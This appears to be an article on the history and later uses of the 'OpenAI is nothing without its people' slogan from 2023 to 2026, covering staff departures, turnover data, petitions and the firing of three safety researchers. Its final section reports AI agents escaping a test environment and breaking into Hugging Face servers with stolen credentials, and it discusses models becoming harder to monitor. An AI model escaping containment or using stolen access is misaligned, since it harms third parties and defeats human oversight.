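In 2024 Toner and McCauley wrote in The Economist that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". One badly prepared firing is too little evidence for such a general claim. A board that had published its reasons and had a new chief executive ready whom the staff respected might have kept more of them on its side. But it would still have been asking employees to risk a lot of money on its judgement.

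Sutskever testified that over the weekend the directors also discussed a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. He was "very unhappy" about it and recalled Toner as the most supportive director. He did not know which side had approached the other. The talks ended quickly because of practical obstacles.

The proposal makes Toner's remark about the company's destruction easier to understand. OpenAI had promised in its Charter to help a safety-conscious rival that was close to AGI. A director who took that promise seriously could believe that OpenAI might serve its mission by ceasing to exist as a separate company. Many employees would have seen the same plan as giving their work away to a competitor.

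### Had the staff abandoned the Charter?

Critics of the revolt thought the reaction to Toner's remark revealed what the employees really believed. She had said roughly what the Charter implies, and the employees treated it as proof that she was a fanatic. One critic concluded that Altman had won long before the firing, by filling the company with people who did not believe in its founding principles.

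Many employees joined in because they thought they were defending the mission. They wrote in the letter that the board had undermined it, and Campbell backed Altman because she wanted OpenAI to survive. Sutskever had not abandoned the Charter either. He rejected Toner's remark as applied to November 2023, but not in every case. He disagreed with her about whether humanity would be better off with OpenAI under Altman or with no OpenAI.

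However, the letter quotes the remark as if it were indefensible, without arguing the point. This suggests that many signers had never seriously considered that following the Charter might mean losing the company.

Campbell had supported Altman's return to keep OpenAI together, but she was uneasy about the board that resulted. She testified that the new directors did not have "the same kind of safety experience" as the ones they replaced. Altman's return also meant that OpenAI lost two of the directors most willing to restrain it.

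## Parodies, departures and later uses of the slogan, 2023 to 2026

While OpenAI's staff were posting the slogan across X, other users were posting many jokes about the company. Few of the jokes were about the slogan, though Abrams and Williams teased the staff a little by calling their posts a "copy-and-paste virtual rendition" of "I'm Spartacus".

### Jokes from the week of the firing

The BBC writer's favourite comment on the affair came from Andrzej Dragan, a professor of quantum physics, who wrote that the people building AGI were "unable to predict consequences of their actions three days in advance". The joke fits only Sutskever, who led the research and was one of the four directors who fired Altman on a Friday. They misjudged the staff, nearly all of whom opposed them by Monday. The other three directors didn't build AI, and the employees, who did, predicted the consequences of their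 own actions rather well.

An OpenAI employee who posts as roon mocked the company on the Monday, writing, "in retrospect i should've been worried about the governance structure of openai". Below it he put a dense old diagram of ten divine attributes connected by channels, from the Jewish mystical tradition of Kabbalah. "In retrospect" was the joke, because employees with stakes had signed papers about that structure. The post had more than 2,000 likes within a day, according to Know Your Meme.

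Most of the other memes did not depend on the slogan. Morris (2023) reported in *Elon Musk is enjoying changing the subject to OpenAI’s implosion* that Musk mocked Altman for not having been fired on Microsoft Teams. Sutskever had used Google Meet. Others joked that Nadella had won the weekend, or that if even Altman could lose his job to the AI industry, everyone else would too. Know Your Meme's entry has screenshots of four slogan posts but no parody of them, though its editors last updated it on 22 November 2023, so it would not include anything later.

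Few rewordings of the slogan are on record. The clearest example is by the writer Rohit Krishnan, who wrote in 2024, "Anthropic is nothing without its OpenAI people". This was close to literally true, since seven former OpenAI leaders founded Anthropic and two other prominent OpenAI researchers, Jan Leike and John Schulman, moved there that year. Other versions probably existed, but jokes on X are hard to find later unless somebody copies them. People who wanted to mock the slogan also had little need to change it, because they could quote it word for word whenever somebody left OpenAI.

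### The departures of 2024

OpenAI's official account posted the slogan, which employees had used against the board, on 22 November 2023, when the dispute was over. Later resignations were a little more awkward because the company itself had endorsed the slogan.

Sutskever announced in May 2024 that he was leaving. Leike, who led the superalignment team with him, immediately followed with a post that read "I resigned". Fortune (2024) described them as the latest of several safety researchers to leave, after Leopold Aschenbrenner, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders. As he left, Leike wrote publicly that safety at OpenAI had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

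Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance, traced part of his decision to leave to the week of the slogan. He told Fortune (2024) that his worries about OpenAI's culture had begun earlier, but that the removal of three safety-minded directors "sort of sealed the deal". He said he had not seen what happened behind the scenes. He estimated that about half of the roughly 30 people working on long-term AGI safety had left by August.

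Murati, chief research officer Bob McGrew and Barret Zoph, a vice president of research, resigned on 25 September. The next day, Hetzner (2024) recalled in *Sam Altman says it’s relentless and all-consuming to run OpenAI teams* that the slogan had been the company's "unifying motto" and that Murati had shared it. He wrote that it appeared to be "aging poorly". Only three of the eleven founders remained, and one of them, Brockman, was on leave until the end of the year.

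Departures were heavy at the top of the company. Within about ten months of the revolt, at least a quarter of the first twelve people listed on the staff letter, including Murati, McGrew and Sutskever, had left or said they were leaving.

### How many of the people were left?

Turnover looked much lower among ordinary employees. For *OpenAI’s leadership is in upheaval, but overall turnover looks shockingly low* (2024), Sherwood News took all 702 names from the latest published version of the staff letter it could find. Live Data Technologies, a data company, checked the names against LinkedIn and other public sources for changes of employer. The company found that 41 people, about 6 percent, had left by September 2024.

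This is probably an undercount, since some people don't update their profiles for months after leaving a job, and others have no public profile. The method also leaves out people who never signed, such as Leike, and they may have been more likely to leave. But the list omits only about 68 of the roughly 770 employees, so even if all of them had left too, the total would be 109 people, or 14 percent. The great majority of the staff who had threatened to go to Microsoft were apparently still at OpenAI.

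A month later the journalist Garrison Lovely wrote in The Obsolete Newsletter that the people OpenAI was supposedly nothing without were by then "mostly different". This seems to contradict the earlier point, but both are true, because hiring had changed the staff far more than resignations had. The company had grown to about 1,700 employees, so the staff of November 2023 would have made up only 45 percent of it even if nobody had left.

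Lovely was more worried about which people had left. He wrote his article because Miles Brundage, the senior adviser on readiness for AGI, had resigned, and OpenAI was disbanding his team. Brundage had been among the first to sign the staff letter. Lovely looked up four papers that Brundage had co-written in 2019 and 2020 and found that only five of the 29 authors then at OpenAI were still there. He conceded that five years is a very long time at a start-up. He had also spoken to at least one signatory who changed their mind about the letter after learning more.

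By 2026 OpenAI had about 4,500 employees, so the original 770 could make up at most 17 percent of the company. The real share must be lower, because some of them have left.

OpenAI continued to gain value after Murati, Sutskever and Schulman left. In September 2024 the critic Gary Marcus thought investors would be "absolutely insane" to value the company at $150 billion with so many of its best people leaving, but by the spring of 2026 they valued it at $852 billion. These departures don't settle whether the slogan was literally true, because the threat in November 2023 was that nearly everyone would leave in the same week, with no time to replace them, and that has not happened.

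### Meta's hiring and the return of three researchers

Over about two months in the summer of 2025, Meta hired more than a dozen people from OpenAI for its new AI unit. Wagner (2025) reported in *Meta says OpenAI hire is superintelligence group chief scientist* that one of them, Shengjia Zhao, who had worked on the original ChatGPT, became the unit's chief scientist. At least two of the recruits, Jason Wei and Hyung Won Chung, had posted the slogan. The source for their move to Meta is a finance blog, *Jason Wei & Hyung Won Chung* (2025), which is weaker evidence than a news report.

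Altman responded that Meta's behaviour felt "somewhat distasteful" and that Meta had not managed to get OpenAI's top people (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman scoffs at Mark Zuckerberg’s AI recruitment drive*). This is an ordinary thing for a chief executive to tell worried staff, but singling out top people fits poorly with the slogan. The 2023 posts were powerful because engineers and executives used the same words, as if OpenAI needed all of them equally.

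People arguing online about Altman's response brought the slogan up again. One found the simultaneous posts creepy and compared them to Jonestown, the settlement where more than 900 members of an American cult died in 1978. Another called the comparison uncharitable. This person argued that the slogan would be sinister if employees had to keep repeating it, but they had posted it once, and it made more sense as an attempt to be heard by speaking together. The reply seems right about the form of the posts, although employees can feel pressure to join even a one-off campaign.

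Three researchers also moved in the other direction in January 2026, when Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz left Thinking Machines, the start-up Murati had founded, for OpenAI. Zoph had resigned from OpenAI on the same day as Murati. A former OpenAI researcher in touch with the start-up's staff told Fortune (2026) that the departures had "more to do with money than otherwise". OpenAI was talking about going public within a year or two, which would let employees sell their shares much sooner than they could at a young company.

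### "Sam this is very bad"

A second catchphrase from the crisis became public only at the 2026 trial. Murati had texted Altman on the Sunday evening, "Sam this is very bad." The text inspired countless memes, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman makes a high-stakes appearance in his court bout* (2026).

Anyone can attach the line to a picture of a disaster without knowing who Sam is or what was bad. The slogan, however, is about one company, and people need to know about the revolt to find it funny.

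Murati sent the text hours before she and her colleagues began posting the slogan. On X they sounded confident that OpenAI belonged to its employees, but she was privately telling Altman that they were losing. Her text was fairly accurate at the time, although the memes make it look like a comic understatement.

### The petition of July 2026

In 2026 OpenAI employees took part in another mass signing, this time alongside employees of competing companies. *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July, asks the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development, in case that becomes necessary. By the next day, more than 1,200 people at the leading AI companies had signed it (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

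*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) had 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI, according to a copy of the list that a user named akrolsmir saved on the first day. Nearly a quarter of all signatories were anonymous. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, later gave a total of 1,324, and by October the number from OpenAI had risen to 394.

That is about 9 percent of OpenAI's staff, compared with 97 percent for the 2023 letter. The comparison is a little unfair because the petition's signers had no fired chief executive to bring back, faced no deadline and weren't threatening anyone. Jakub Pachocki, who had quit on the day of Altman's firing and was now OpenAI's chief scientist, signed the petition. Sutskever and Schulman, who now worked at other companies, also signed.

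### Three firings and the slogan's return

Around the end of September 2026, OpenAI fired three people who worked on safety: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The firings followed an incident OpenAI had disclosed in July, in which a swarm of its AI agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation, and Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the independent evaluator OpenAI had asked to examine the incident.

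The three gave different accounts of why they had lost their jobs, collected in Forlini (2026), *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company had cited her access to an executive's email, which she had needed for recruiting and which the IT department had not removed when she asked. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests.

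On 8 October Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They denied leaking a story about models that would be harder to monitor, and said the leak had damaged their work. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to give outside auditors a place inside the company, and to avoid developments that would make its most advanced models harder to monitor through methods such as reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. They also asked for clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety groups, since colleagues were now "left guessing where the line is".

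OpenAI replied the next day that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) notes that the company gave no more detail. It is hard to judge who is right. The three had an obvious interest in making their conduct look normal, and they conceded that OpenAI was still writing its policies on the investigation while Korbak was working on it. But OpenAI called its policies clear without telling the public which ones the three had broken.

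Other safety staff were leaving by choice. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that David Robinson, who had led transparency work on the safety team, had quit and argued in The Atlantic that AI companies should run like nuclear plants. Wang wrote that she and her two colleagues would not be the last to go unless employees took a stand.

In the letter, the three made the same appeal more gently. They closed by urging their former colleagues to keep holding OpenAI to its mission and repeated the slogan, writing, "As we know, OpenAI is nothing without its people."

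Korbak, Wang and Balesni used the slogan to ask OpenAI's staff to stay and keep watch on the company, whereas employees in 2023 had used it to remind the board that the company would lose its value if they left. None of the three appears to have worked at OpenAI during the revolt. Wang had been an intern there in 2019 and returned in 2025, Balesni was at the safety organization Apollo Research in 2023, and Korbak joined OpenAI after working at Anthropic.
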